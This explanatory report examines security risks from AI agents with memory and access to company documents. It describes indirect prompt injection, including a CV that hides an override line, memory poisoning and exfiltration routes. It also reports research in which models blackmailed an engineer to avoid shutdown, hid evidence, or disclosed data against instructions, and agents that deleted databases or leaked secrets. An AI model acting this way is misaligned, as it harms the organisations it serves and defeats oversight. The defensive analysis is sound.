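# Security risks of AI agents with persistent memory and access to an organisation's documents

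## What the agent consists of: documents, search, memory and credentials

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calling software tools to search, read, write and send, with little or no human action between steps. Many organisations now give agents standing access to their document store, the systems that hold their files, mail, chats and wikis. Many of these agents also have persistent memory, which is text or data that an agent saves in one session and reads in later ones. An agent with both can find a clause in a contract from years ago and present the answer in the format its user asked for last month.

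The combination also creates security problems. A document store contains a lot of text that outsiders wrote, such as supplier emails, attached contracts and copied web pages. The agent reads that text alongside confidential material, can act on what it reads, and can carry some of it into later sessions.

The large workplace suites already offer both document access and memory. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant inside Word, Outlook and Teams, draws on a user's emails, files, chats and meetings. Microsoft turns this access on by default for people with a Copilot licence. Copilot's memory, still in preview, is also on unless an administrator turns it off. OpenAI's *Company knowledge in ChatGPT* describes a plugin that searches an organisation's connected sources, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026) list live access to Google Drive, SharePoint and Teams, and an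 optional activity history that works only with the product's Memories feature. In April, Google's *Introducing Workspace Intelligence, with admin controls* (2026) announced that its Gemini assistant would draw on Gmail, Chat, Calendar and Drive. Google Cloud sells "persistent team memory" in a separate product, Gemini Enterprise. Anthropic offers Claude customers on its Team and Enterprise plans a search across documents, chat and email, and those plans gained memory in 2025, as VentureBeat reported. Where these features are on by default, an organisation can be running such an agent without anyone having approved it as a project.

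### An example firm

In this invented example, a firm of 2,000 people holds 1,000,000 documents and runs a contracts agent for 40 users. The agent reads a shared inbox, searches the document store, keeps a memory and can send email. A typical user can open 60,000 documents, or 6% of the store. Together, the 40 users can open 180,000, and none of them can open the other 820,000. Their access overlaps heavily. If all 40 are typical, the average document within the 180,000 is open to about 13 of them. The agent retrieves 5,000 passages a day, an average of 125 per user.

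### One request from start to finish

Suppose a contracts manager asks the agent to check whether the agreement with a haulage supplier renews automatically and, if it does, to tell the supplier that the firm wants new terms.

An ordinary program runs the language model in a loop. New America's policy brief *AI Agents and Memory* calls this program the orchestrator and lists it among an agent's main parts, with the model, the tools, the memory and the credentials for logging in to other systems. The orchestrator assembles the model's input from the firm's standing instructions (the system prompt), any memory entries that seem relevant, and the manager's question. The model responds with a request to run the search tool with the query "haulage agreement renewal". The orchestrator runs the search, using a credential that the document store accepts, adds the passages it gets back to the input,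 and runs the model again.

This step can repeat many times. The model may request the whole contract, then the latest email thread with the supplier in the shared inbox. The agent adds each result to the model's input. Eventually the model writes an email and calls the tool that sends it, then writes an answer for the manager. Finally, the agent saves a note to its memory, perhaps that this supplier's contract renews every March unless the firm gives 90 days' notice.

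Microsoft describes a simpler version of the same path for Copilot. When the user enters a prompt, Copilot adds material from data the user has permission to access, a step known as grounding. It then sends the enlarged prompt to the model, returns the answer to the app, and stores the exchange in the user's chat history. An agent differs mainly in repeating the grounding and model steps, and in having tools that change things.

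An agent can also run without a person starting it. Since August 2026, members of ChatGPT Enterprise workspaces have been able to set up tasks that run whenever a new Gmail message arrives. The permission is off by default, and an administrator has to grant it. With such a task, the sender of the email controls when the agent runs and supplies part of what it reads.

### How the search finds passages

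Retrieval means searching the document store and adding the resulting passages to the model's input. It usually relies on an index, a searchable copy of the documents that software prepares in advance.

To build the index, software first cuts each document into passages, or chunks. Developers measure these in tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes. Passages overlap so that a clause cut off at the end of one can appear whole in the next. Microsoft recommends starting with passages of 512 tokens, about 2,000 characters, and an overlap of 25%. The default in OpenAI's *Vector Stores* is 800 tokens with an overlap of 400. With those settings, each passage starts 400 tokens after the start of the previous one, so a contract of 10,000 tokens becomes 24 passages and most of its sentences appear in two of them.

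An embedding model, a smaller relative of the language model, then turns each passage into a vector, which is a list of numbers. OpenAI uses 256 numbers per passage by default. Training has arranged these vectors so that passages with similar meanings point in similar directions. When a query arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a vector q, and the search compares q with the vector p of each passage by cosine similarity:

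similarity(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| |p|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the results, and the bottom divides out the vectors' lengths. A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they have no relation. With only two numbers per vector, a query at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.96 against a passage at (0.6, 0.8) and 0 against one at (−0.6, 0.8). The search returns the k passages with the highest scores, called the "k nearest neighbours". Microsoft documents this procedure for its own search service. The query about renewal can therefore find a clause under which the agreement "shall continue for successive terms of twelve months", although the two share no important word.

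Vector search is poor at matching exact names and reference numbers, so commercial systems usually run a keyword search as well. Microsoft runs the two in parallel and merges the results. OpenAI's search tool also rewrites the user's query, splits complicated queries into several, and reorders the results before the model sees them. By default, it then adds at most 20 passages to the model's input, according to OpenAI documentation quoted in a developer-forum thread, *Understanding Chunking and Duplicate File Handling in OpenAI's Vector Store*. If the contracts agent used these settings, its 5,000 passages a day would amount to 250 full searches and up to 4 million tokens, or more than 5,000 pages of text, which is more than any reviewer would read.

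The formula measures closeness of subject but has no term for who wrote a passage, when, or whether it is true, so a supplier's own summary of the contract can score higher than the signed contract. A basic nearest-neighbour search also returns its k passages even when none of them answers the question. Cutting up a document separates text from its surroundings, so Microsoft suggests attaching the document's title to passages from the middle of a long file. But a title may not reveal that the file is a superseded draft or came from outside the organisation. A passage in such a case lacks provenance, a record of where it came from.

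Some products do not copy documents in advance. Microsoft is previewing connectors that read outside systems live, without adding their contents to the index, and OpenAI retired its administrator-managed synced copies in October 2026 in favour of live connections. This leaves fewer copies of sensitive text to protect, but the retrieved passages still enter the model's input.

### Temporary input and persistent memory

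The model can only take into account what fits in its context window, the maximum length of its input. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) likens the window to human working memory, since both have limited capacity. When the session ends, the window's contents stop having any effect unless something has saved them. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a bigger window improves recall within a session, but that nothing in it automatically carries over to the next one.

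Persistent memory needs its own components. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) defines it as three parts, M = (S, W, R). S is the store of saved entries, W is a write function that turns the current context into a change to the store, and R is a retrieval function that takes a query and returns a subset of the entries. Retrieval can use the same vector comparison as the document search, which makes the memory a second, smaller document store that the agent writes itself. The agent may write to memory at a user's explicit request or without one, for instance when it condenses a long session into a summary.

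Copilot stores its memory entries in a hidden folder in the user's mailbox. Microsoft keeps a saved memory until the user deletes it, even if the user has already deleted the chat it came from.

Dash and colleagues divide long-term memory into three kinds. Factual memory holds statements about the user or the surroundings, such as the March renewal date. Experience memory holds records of past tasks and their outcomes, for example that the agent asked this supplier for 60-day payment terms in June and the supplier refused. Procedural memory holds saved instructions for a type of task, such as the order of checks for a new contract and the person to email when a liability cap is missing. Other authors use the psychological terms semantic, episodic and procedural memory for much the same division.

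The boundaries between these kinds of memory are not sharp. *Procedural Memory for Language Agents* (2026) calls the division "a useful idealization" and treats workflows that an agent extracts from its own past tasks as boundary cases. Entries can also change kind. If the agent has recorded a supplier refusing 60-day terms three times, a summarising step might save the general statement that the supplier never accepts them. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* finds this conversion of episodes into knowledge particularly neglected, because it depends on hand-written rules or periodic summaries by a model, both of which are fragile and hard to validate.

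Memory entries pose different risks depending on how directly they control an agent's later behaviour. A wrong fact may spoil an answer, but an agent will follow a wrong procedure each time a matching task comes up, so Dash and colleagues rate procedural memory as the higher-impact target. Business skills, a Microsoft feature in preview, stores an organisation's processes as plain-language instructions for several agents to share, so an error in one would reach every agent that uses it. Even simple entries can steer an agent, however. Microsoft describes persistent memory as a "configuration layer" and warns that a memory can influence which tools an agent picks, and what it refuses to do, long after the session that produced it.

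Most of this memory is text, which an auditor can at least read, but future agents may store memory in other forms. Lin and colleagues describe an experimental system, MemT-1.0, that keeps its memory in a matrix of numbers. Correcting a fact in that system requires first working out which updates to the matrix produced it.

### Why text can act as an instruction

When the model runs, its input contains the firm's instructions, the manager's question, some memory entries, passages from contracts and perhaps an email from the supplier. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens and computes what is likely to come next. Developers put markers between the parts, but the markers are also tokens in that sequence. They influence how the model treats each part without enforcing it.

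*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. Prompt injection occurs when the model follows text in something the agent reads, such as this CV, as if it were an instruction from its user. The term dates from 2022. Security writers often call the CV case "indirect" prompt injection because the attacker never touches the system and only writes something it will later process.

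The post's title compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. SQL is the language in which programs query databases, and for years attackers typed SQL commands into web forms and got the database to run them. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the user's text separately, so the database engine never interprets the text as a command. Language models have no equivalent separation. Developers can train a model to prioritise its user's instructions, or mark outside text as data, and David C accepts that such measures make attacks harder. But these measures add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks, and he thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is. This is a forecast, and better training could make successful attacks rarer. Whoever approves an agent would still have to estimate how often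 attacks will succeed, without the guarantee that parameterised queries give database programmers.

If an agent saves hostile content to its persistent memory, that content can re-enter its input in a later session, even after the original email or file is gone. Memory poisoning means causing an agent to save false or hostile content that affects later sessions.

### Access tokens and access-control lists

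The damage an injected instruction can do depends on what the agent can access. David C's rule is to assume the worst an attacker could do with direct use of the agent's tools.

Two ordinary security mechanisms determine what the agent can reach. Each document has an access-control list, which names the people and groups who may open it. The agent presents an access token, a digital credential that lets its holder use a system within stated limits until it expires or someone revokes it. (Access tokens are unrelated to the tokens that make up text.) When the contracts agent searches, the document store uses the access token to identify whose permissions apply and checks them against the lists.

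The token may carry the permissions of the person asking or those of another account. Copilot works within the permissions of the signed-in user. Recurring tasks that teams can share in ChatGPT Enterprise use the permissions of whichever account an administrator or colleague has connected. The contracts agent could open 60,000 documents with a typical user's permissions, or 180,000 with an account that covers everyone the agent serves.

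## How an agent's access differs from an employee's

The contracts manager could have handled the haulage renewal herself, with ordinary search software and the 60,000 documents she can open. If the agent does the job with her permissions, the access-control lists allow it to open the same documents, but it uses that access differently.

### The comparison point by point

Suppose the manager opens 40 documents on a busy day, while the agent retrieves 5,000 passages for its 40 users. That is 125 passages per user, or about three for each document the manager opens, and a passage is shorter than a document. Volume matters more if someone misdirects the agent. The manager would need 1,500 working days, about six years, to open all 60,000 documents her permissions cover, whereas the agent could retrieve a passage from each in 12 days at 5,000 a day. The agent could also work faster, because the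 5,000 figure reflects what its users need, not the software's limit.

The agent also works at night and at weekends. A security team would notice an employee opening hundreds of contracts at 3 a.m., but the same activity is harder to spot in an agent that starts whenever an email arrives, because it can run at any hour.

An agent's reach across departments is wider in practice than that of an employee with the same permissions. Someone in procurement rarely looks in the personnel folders, even if a careless setting has left them open, because she has no reason to and may not know they exist. An agent can search every connected source with one query. According to the privacy association IAPP, Ashley Zlatinov of Anthropic said agents can retain information across tasks and reach several systems at once, which earlier software did only "in a much more targeted way".

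An employee who comes across a spreadsheet of colleagues' salaries usually realises that it is confidential and that someone has made a mistake. It is hard to predict whether an agent will treat the file as odd. *LEGION* (2026), a benchmark in which agents search a simulated company for faint signals amid misleading noise, found that agents fail in different ways from people, although a larger comparison with people is still under way.

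People also follow instructions they shouldn't, such as those in fraudulent emails, but a clerk who finds a request to forward password-reset emails in a supplier's contract will probably think it strange. The agent may comply, and wording that works on it once is likely to work for all 40 users. IAPP also quotes Justin Webb, a lawyer at Snap, who warned that if an agent reads someone's calendar, an attacker could compromise that person just by sending an invitation.

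Employees also carry information from one task to the next, but they mostly know what not to repeat. An agent's developers have to build in limits on what it repeats from memory. If the 40 users share one memory, a price the agent read in a restricted contract could appear in an answer to someone who cannot open that contract.

Accountability is harder to assign for an agent than for an employee, who can explain her actions and lose her job. When an agent causes harm, responsibility has to fall on the person who made the request, the team that built the agent or the vendor. IAPP notes that agents can blur the distinction in data-protection law between a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. A forgotten agent can also keep running, whereas someone closes an employee's accounts when she leaves.

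The logs may not help much in reconstructing an incident. If the agent borrows the manager's permissions, the document store may record her name against files she never saw. RK (2026, *AI agents are exposing a security gap between the data they read*) adds that many teams do not record an agent's intermediate decisions in enough detail. Repeating the request may not help either, since the sequence of tool calls varies from run to run. A company could keep fuller logs, but Webb warned that a court might order it to hand them over.

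### Inherited risk or new risk

Security writers disagree about whether this is a new kind of risk. Cosgrove (2026), in *AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it*, argues that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. According to Centric Consulting, inappropriate access builds up when organisations copy permissions from one employee to the next, people change roles without losing their old access, and "temporary" file shares stay open because nobody reviews them. Sensitive files used to go unnoticed because finding them took effort, which agents remove. On this view, an organisation mostly needs to do the access clean-up it has put off. RK also favours familiar remedies, such as narrow permissions and approval for risky actions, because most of the weaknesses lie in the systems around the model and would remain even with a better model.

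Other writers think permissions are only part of the problem. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Agents Are Here. Security Must Be an Accelerator for AI Transformation* argues that agents chain actions together, work with other agents and run continuously, so access controls alone cannot contain them. In one of its examples, a research agent reads a malicious web page and passes its instructions to a trusted financial agent, which then discloses data. Schuett (2026), in *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem*, stresses that agents can improvise while using legitimate credentials. Memory strengthens this argument because a bad instruction can outlast the session in which the agent read it.

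If the risk comes from the permissions an agent inherits, an employee with the same access could do the same damage, only more slowly. Incidents should then mostly involve documents that too many people could open, and should become rare once an organisation corrects its permissions. If the risk is new, agents with correct permissions should still cause incidents, and the number should rise when an organisation turns on memory or lets the agent read outsiders' text without changing permissions. The best evidence would come from changing permissions, memory and exposure to outsiders' text one at a time.

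Much of the evidence does not distinguish between problems caused by loose permissions and problems caused by agents improvising. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports an EMA survey in which 65% of enterprises had seen agents act beyond their intended scope, which either could explain. *Most risky AI agent behavior needs no attacker* (Zorz, 2026) reports data from Pluto Security showing that most risky behaviour comes from access agents already have. That would include agents misusing access they rightly hold, so the data do not establish that inherited permissions are the cause.

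*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Willison, 2025) analyses an attack in which hostile text in an outsider's email could make Copilot leak data that its user was entitled to read. Better data management would have left less to steal, but the attack did not depend on poor management. The inherited view therefore explains how much an agent can expose better than it explains why the exposure happens.

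### Harm without an attacker

Some incidents involve no hostile text, so an agent with access to company files needs safety as well as security. SC Media describes security as protecting systems from people who intend harm, and safety as keeping complex systems reliable even when nobody intends harm.

In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a report for the security company Cyera, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) collected 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026. The records came from incident databases, OECD trackers, safety research, the security press and online threads about failures. Halamish and Tokarev used a series of prompts to Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the records, select relevant cases and group them, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 verified cases, including 188 in which an AI system directly harmed an organisation without an outside attacker.

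The figures in Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) are not quite consistent. The report's three categories add up to 218 cases: 59 of poor access control or bypassed safeguards, 22 of exposed data and secrets, and 137 of damage such as deleted files and runaway bills. Elsewhere it counts 18 exposure cases, and it also describes the 188 cases as ones that involved production systems, the live systems a business runs on. Some examples fit the theme only loosely. The report lists the exposure of 3.7 million Sears customer records, but attributes it to a publicly accessible database or interface, which can happen without an agent. Cyera also has a commercial interest, as the report belongs to a series that promotes its Agent Guardian product.

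Few of the cases resemble a document agent's work. The largest group is 65 deletions, overwhelmingly by coding agents. In April 2026 one of these agents took nine seconds to erase the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, and recovery took more than two days. Only about a tenth of the 218 cases involve data exposure. Halamish and Tokarev believe that organisations underreport it, which is plausible because a leaked file, unlike a deleted database, may cause no visible damage. The rate of incidents can't be calculated from these cases, because nobody knows how many agents were running. Reports rose sharply from December 2025, but so did the use of coding agents.

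Glow, another security vendor, found exposures on a larger scale. Its *PixelLeak* identified more than 13,000 internal images that coding agents used by developers at over 300 organisations had published openly on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Heaton (2026) explains in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself* that developers had asked their agents to attach before-and-after screenshots to proposed code changes, but GitHub's command-line tool could not attach pictures. A person would have dragged the image into a browser. The agents instead created public repositories, put the screenshots there and linked to them from the private proposals. In 93% of cases the repository belonged to an employee's personal account, which company checks did not cover. This is inherited access, because the agents used permissions that the developers had, but the agents devised the workaround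 themselves.

*'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a November 2026 case in which a coding assistant repeatedly exposed passwords. When the assistant could not find a configuration file while reviewing code, it collected all the variables on the computer, where programs often keep credentials, and leaked live passwords. Over 10 sessions it repeatedly read whole configuration files, exposing production passwords and tokens for a human-resources system. The "confession" in the headline is weak evidence of the cause, since a model can write a convincing but wrong explanation of its behaviour. The repetition matters more, because most people would stop after one serious warning about passwords, whereas Udinmwen describes agents as lacking institutional memory and ignoring past warnings. An agent with persistent memory will not necessarily do better, because it may save the details of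 a task without saving the correction.

An agent can also save credentials that it should not keep. *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (TechTalks, 2026) describes a study by the security firm Lakera of a hidden file used by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The file stores the commands a developer has chosen to "allow always", including any credentials in them. A developer who publishes the project without excluding the file also publishes those credentials.

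### When models misuse what they read

The agents in these cases handled legitimate tasks clumsily, whereas Anthropic's 2025 experiments on "agentic misalignment" tested whether models would knowingly misuse what they read in company email. The researchers gave models a goal and tools in a fictional company, then offered an unethical way to reach the goal or avoid a shutdown. In one scenario the model could blackmail an engineer who was about to shut it down, and in another it could send confidential files to a competitor. Models from many developers sometimes took the harmful option. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*.

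The contrived scenarios may partly explain the misbehaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why* (the longer technical account), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaves as it expects a fictional AI to behave. In one test of research sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. So the 96% is a poor estimate of what happens in an ordinary office. But real inboxes also contain dismissals, lawsuits and personal secrets, and a model might treat some of those as part of a story too.

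Kutasov and colleagues attribute the behaviour mainly to Claude 4's safety training, nearly all of which consisted of chat without tools. Every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail entirely in this test, but that does not establish how the models behave elsewhere. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on similar scenarios, and its blackmail rate was near zero, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Training on examples of advice to users facing ethical dilemmas generalised better. Anthropic accepts that its audits cannot yet rule out catastrophic autonomous action.

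Publishing the scenarios has also made them less useful as tests. When *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) re-ran the blackmail and espionage scenarios, every model clearly refused the espionage. The paper concludes that a real test needs harder, less public scenarios. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) points out another limit of the original experiments, which measured harm to the company's legitimate interests. It instead tests what agents do when the company's interests conflict with the law.

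*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a follow-up by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), includes a conflict of that sort, alongside cases of sabotage and mislabelled data. In that scenario, an agent runs on the laptop of a founder who is closing his company. The files show a $35,000 transfer to the founder and a lawyer's instruction not to notify investors of their payout until she has approved the figure. The founder has the agent send an unapproved figure, and later asks it to clean up the line recording the transfer. The researchers ran each model 20 times and counted the runs in which it altered company records in a way that could hide evidence. DeepSeek V4 did so in all 20, GPT-5.5 in 13 and Claude Opus 4.8 in one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did, although zero in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 16%.

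Some models erred in the opposite direction. In one run GPT-5.5 passed details from the founder's files to the lawyer over Slack. It later warned the investors, although the founder had told it to take no further action. Its motive may have been good, but it disclosed confidential data without permission, and it could have been wrong about the fraud. In a related scenario Gemini 3.1 Pro found a confidential personnel file to help its user blackmail a fellow board member.

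Lynch and colleagues searched for failures and adjusted the scenarios against particular models, so they warn against using the rates to rank models. Some models also wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. Given these results, a low score on last year's blackmail test is weak grounds for approving an agent. A reviewer can be much more confident about what the agent will be able to access than about how it will behave.

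### The list to make first

Before deciding on credentials or safeguards, the reviewer should write down four things. For the contracts agent, the answers would look like this:

| Question | Contracts agent |
|---|---|
| What can it read? | The shared inbox, its own memory, and 60,000 documents with a typical user's permissions or 180,000 with an account covering everyone it serves |
| Who can write to those sources? | Anyone who knows the inbox's address, suppliers whose contracts the firm files, employees who can edit the documents, and the agent itself |
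| What can it remember? | Facts, records of past tasks and saved procedures, with a note of who shares them and how long they last |
| Where can it send data? | Any email address, plus any links, images or web requests that its software allows |

The second row is the easiest to get wrong, because a folder that only employees can open may still contain text that outsiders wrote. The fourth row also needs care, because data can leave the organisation without an email. An agent can put stolen data in an image's web address, and the user's software sends that data to the attacker's server when it loads the image.

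Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, provides a test to apply to the list. An agent is open to data theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The untrusted content carries the attacker's instructions, the private data is what the attacker wants, and the outgoing channel sends it out. Willison points out that a single tool can supply all three. For example, a GitHub connector could read public reports that anyone can file, open private code, and publish proposed changes containing that code. The contracts agent meets all three conditions in its normal work.

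By June 2025 Willison had listed more than a dozen products with this weakness, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. The vendors fixed most of the flaws quickly, usually by closing the outgoing channel. He is sceptical of products sold as filters for hostile text, because catching 95% of attacks is not good enough in web security. If such a filter's misses are independent, an attacker who sends 20 differently worded emails has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one past it. He advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid having all three conditions together. For the contracts agent, that might mean removing its ability to send email, so the manager would have to send the renewal letter herself.

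An agent can pass the test and still be unsafe, because the test covers only theft. The PocketOS deletion needed no outgoing channel, and no attacker had planted text for the agents that published screenshots. Persistent memory complicates the test because the three conditions can occur in different sessions. An agent might save a hostile instruction from a supplier's email on Monday, with no confidential file open, and act on it on Thursday while working on a restricted contract. The reviewer therefore has to treat all sessions that share a memory as one when applying the test.

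## Choosing the identity and credentials the agent uses

A careless choice of credentials could give the contracts agent access to all 1,000,000 documents the firm holds. The firm can give the agent a service account, let it use each user's access, or give it its own identity and combine that with the user's permissions.

A service account belongs to a program and has its own permissions. It is the easiest option to set up because an administrator grants access once, and the agent can then work for anyone at any hour. Administrators may be tempted to grant access to the whole document store so that no search fails for lack of permission. Even if they limit the account to documents that at least one of the 40 users can open, the agent can open three times as many documents as a typical user. The document store's logs will also record the same account name for every file the agent opens, whoever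 asked for it.

With delegated access, the agent acts with the permissions of the user it is serving, so it can't show a contracts manager a file she couldn't open herself. But the logs may list the agent's actions under her name.

Many agents only appear to work this way. *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (Markovic, 2026) reports data from customers of the vendor Nudge Security on agents that employees build inside project trackers, sales software and automation tools. These agents often run on the credentials of the employee who built them. If colleagues can also use such an agent, it behaves like a service account, because it can answer a junior colleague's question from the creator's files.

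An agent with its own identity has a separate account in the organisation's directory, and the document store checks the agent's permissions as well as the user's. The organisation can then keep the agent out of personnel folders that the user could open, or switch the agent off without locking the user out. But somebody has to decide what the agent may read, and the arrangement only works if the document store can check both identities.

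### How a user lends access to an agent

Cloud services usually handle delegated access through OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a program use someone's account without learning the password. When the contracts manager connects the agent to the document store, the agent's software sends her browser to an authorisation server, which issues access tokens. She signs in there and sees a consent screen listing the scopes the agent requests, which are broad permissions such as "read files" or "send mail".

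If she agrees, the server sends a one-time code to the agent's software through her browser. The software exchanges this code, along with a secret that proves which application it is, for an access token and usually a refresh token. It attaches the access token to every search. When that token expires, often after about an hour, the software uses the refresh token to get a new one without involving the manager, so the agent can keep working at 3 a.m.

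Consent gives less protection than it appears to. A scope such as "read files" typically covers all 60,000 documents the manager can open, although she may only have wanted help with haulage contracts. Markovic reports that these grants stay in place until someone revokes them, often long after the employee has stopped using the tool. The data passes directly between cloud services, so security tools that inspect the company's own network miss it.

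Most access tokens are also bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them, so a thief with a copy doesn't need the manager's password or her phone.

### Recording both the user and the agent

An extension to OAuth can put both identities in one token. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines how software can trade one token for another. The contracts agent would send the authorisation server a subject token representing the manager and an actor token representing the agent. The server can return a new token with the manager in its "sub" field and the agent in its "act" field. The request can also ask for narrower scopes and name the one system where the token will work. In one of the standard's examples, the new token lasts a minute.

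The standard calls this arrangement delegation. It uses the term impersonation for cases where the receiving system can't distinguish the agent from the manager, which is the result if the software sends only the subject token. A developer can therefore use token exchange and still end up with logs that look as if the manager had opened hundreds of contracts overnight.

Naming the agent in the token's "act" field does not restrict what it can open. A document store that ignores the field will give the agent access to everything the manager can open. If the contracts agent passes a file to a translation agent, the token can record both, but the standard requires systems to base access decisions only on the user and the agent now acting. The contracts agent is then listed only for information, so a system can't reduce the translation agent's access on the grounds that the contracts agent is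 untrusted.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) describes a fault at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file for its debugging notes. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write to a protected directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing records. When one user named the billing file as the place for the debugging notes, the operating system checked that the compiler was allowed to write to the directory and let it overwrite the bills.

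The user had no right to change that file, and the code that wrote the notes was correct. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user who ran it and the company that installed it. The compiler could not indicate whose authority it was using when it opened a file.

A contracts agent that uses a service account with broad access has the same fault. Suppose a junior buyer asks it what is happening at one of the firm's depots. The buyer can't open a board paper about closing the depot, but the agent can, because the document store checks only the service account's permissions. Unlike the Tymshare user, the buyer doesn't need to know the file's name, because the search may return the paper as the closest match. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) makes the same connection and predicts that agents will multiply confused deputies "at superhuman rates".

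Delegated access solves the buyer's case, since the store would check the buyer's own permissions. It does not help when the request comes from an outsider. If a supplier emails the agent an instruction to find the manager's salary review and quote it in the reply, the permission check succeeds because the manager is allowed to open the review. The agent then uses her authority for the supplier's purpose.

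Tymshare first tried a command that let a program choose which of its authorities to use. Some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and the conditions for opening a file eventually contained 14 "ands" and "ors". Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which both identify a file and authorise their holder to use it. A user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and could not make it write to the billing file just by knowing that file's name.

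For the haulage renewal, the nearest equivalent is a token that opens only that supplier's contracts and emails. A hostile email could still contain instructions to fetch the salary review, but the agent could not open the review with that token. Hardy warned that systems which added capabilities to older mechanisms sometimes got more of the disadvantages than the advantages. A firm that adds narrow tokens to an ordinary document store risks the same result, particularly if the agent keeps a broad credential for when the narrow one fails.

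### Combining three limits

The agent should be able to reach only what the user, the agent and the task each permit:

effective access = U ∩ A ∩ T

An agent should be able to read a document only if the user can open it, the agent is allowed to read it for any user, and the current task needs it. This applies least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the access its task requires.

Suppose the firm lets the agent read contracts and supplier correspondence, which total 90,000 documents. A typical user can open 25,000 of these, along with 35,000 other documents. When the agent works on her behalf, it can read only the 25,000, so it has no access to any personnel files among the others that someone left open by mistake. If 200 of the 25,000 concern the haulage supplier, a token for renewing that supplier's contract covers only those 200.

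The document store's access-control lists already define which documents the user can open, and an administrator can set the agent's own limits once and review them occasionally. Limiting access to what the task needs is harder because those needs change with every request. Ordinary software has to set the task limit before the agent reads any outside text, since an attacker's text might lead a model that sets its own limits to widen them. For a contract renewal, the software can limit access by supplier number, but a question about unusual liability terms could involve every contract the user can open. If the task limit is too narrow, the agent will miss documents and may answer confidently without them. A sensible start is to enforce both the user's and the agent's limits everywhere, and to add a task limit for narrow tasks and for any task that an incoming email can start.

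The same limits can apply to actions. A manager who is allowed to delete contracts doesn't need an agent that can delete them. Limits on what the agent can read also depend on the search checking permissions each time it runs.

### What a thief gets from each credential

The table shows the most a thief could read at the example firm if the agent's scopes let it read every file its user can open.

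| Stolen credential | Documents exposed | When access ends |
|---|---|---|
| Key to a service account with access to the whole store | 1,000,000 | When the key expires or someone revokes it |
| Key to a service account limited to the 40 users' documents | 180,000 | When the key expires or someone revokes it |
| One user's access token | 60,000 | Often within an hour |
| One user's refresh token | 60,000 | When it expires or someone revokes it, possibly after months |
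| Stored refresh tokens of all 40 users | 180,000 | When they expire or someone revokes them |
| Token for the haulage task alone | 200 | Within minutes, if the firm sets it that way |

With delegated access, an agent that works on the inbox overnight needs access while its users are away, so its software may keep a refresh token for each of them. Someone who breaks into that software can take all 40 tokens and read 180,000 documents, the same number as with the restricted service account. Encrypting the tokens helps little if the attacker controls the server that decrypts them. Comparing one user's token with an unrestricted service account makes delegated access look about 17 times safer, but that comparison leaves out the theft of all the tokens at once.

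Because the users' access overlaps, removing a few tokens hardly reduces the number of exposed documents. One token exposes 60,000 documents, and the other 39 add 120,000 between them, or about 3,100 each. The firm would reduce exposure more by not storing tokens for people who only ask questions during the day. For the overnight work, it could use a service account that can open only the shared inbox and the relevant contract folders. Such an account could expose far less than 40 people's tokens, so delegated access is not always the safer choice.

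### The Salesloft Drift theft

In August 2025, attackers used stolen tokens to take data from hundreds of companies. The tokens came from Drift, a website chat agent from the sales-software firm Salesloft. Customers had connected Drift to their systems, particularly Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records. The attackers broke into Salesloft and used the access that customers had already granted to Drift, so they did not need to trick the agent with hostile text.

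According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the security firm Mandiant investigated and found that the attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025. In that time, the attacker downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. The attacker then got into Drift's Amazon Web Services environment and obtained the tokens for customers' connections. In September, CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the attacker entered either system or why the tokens were stored there.

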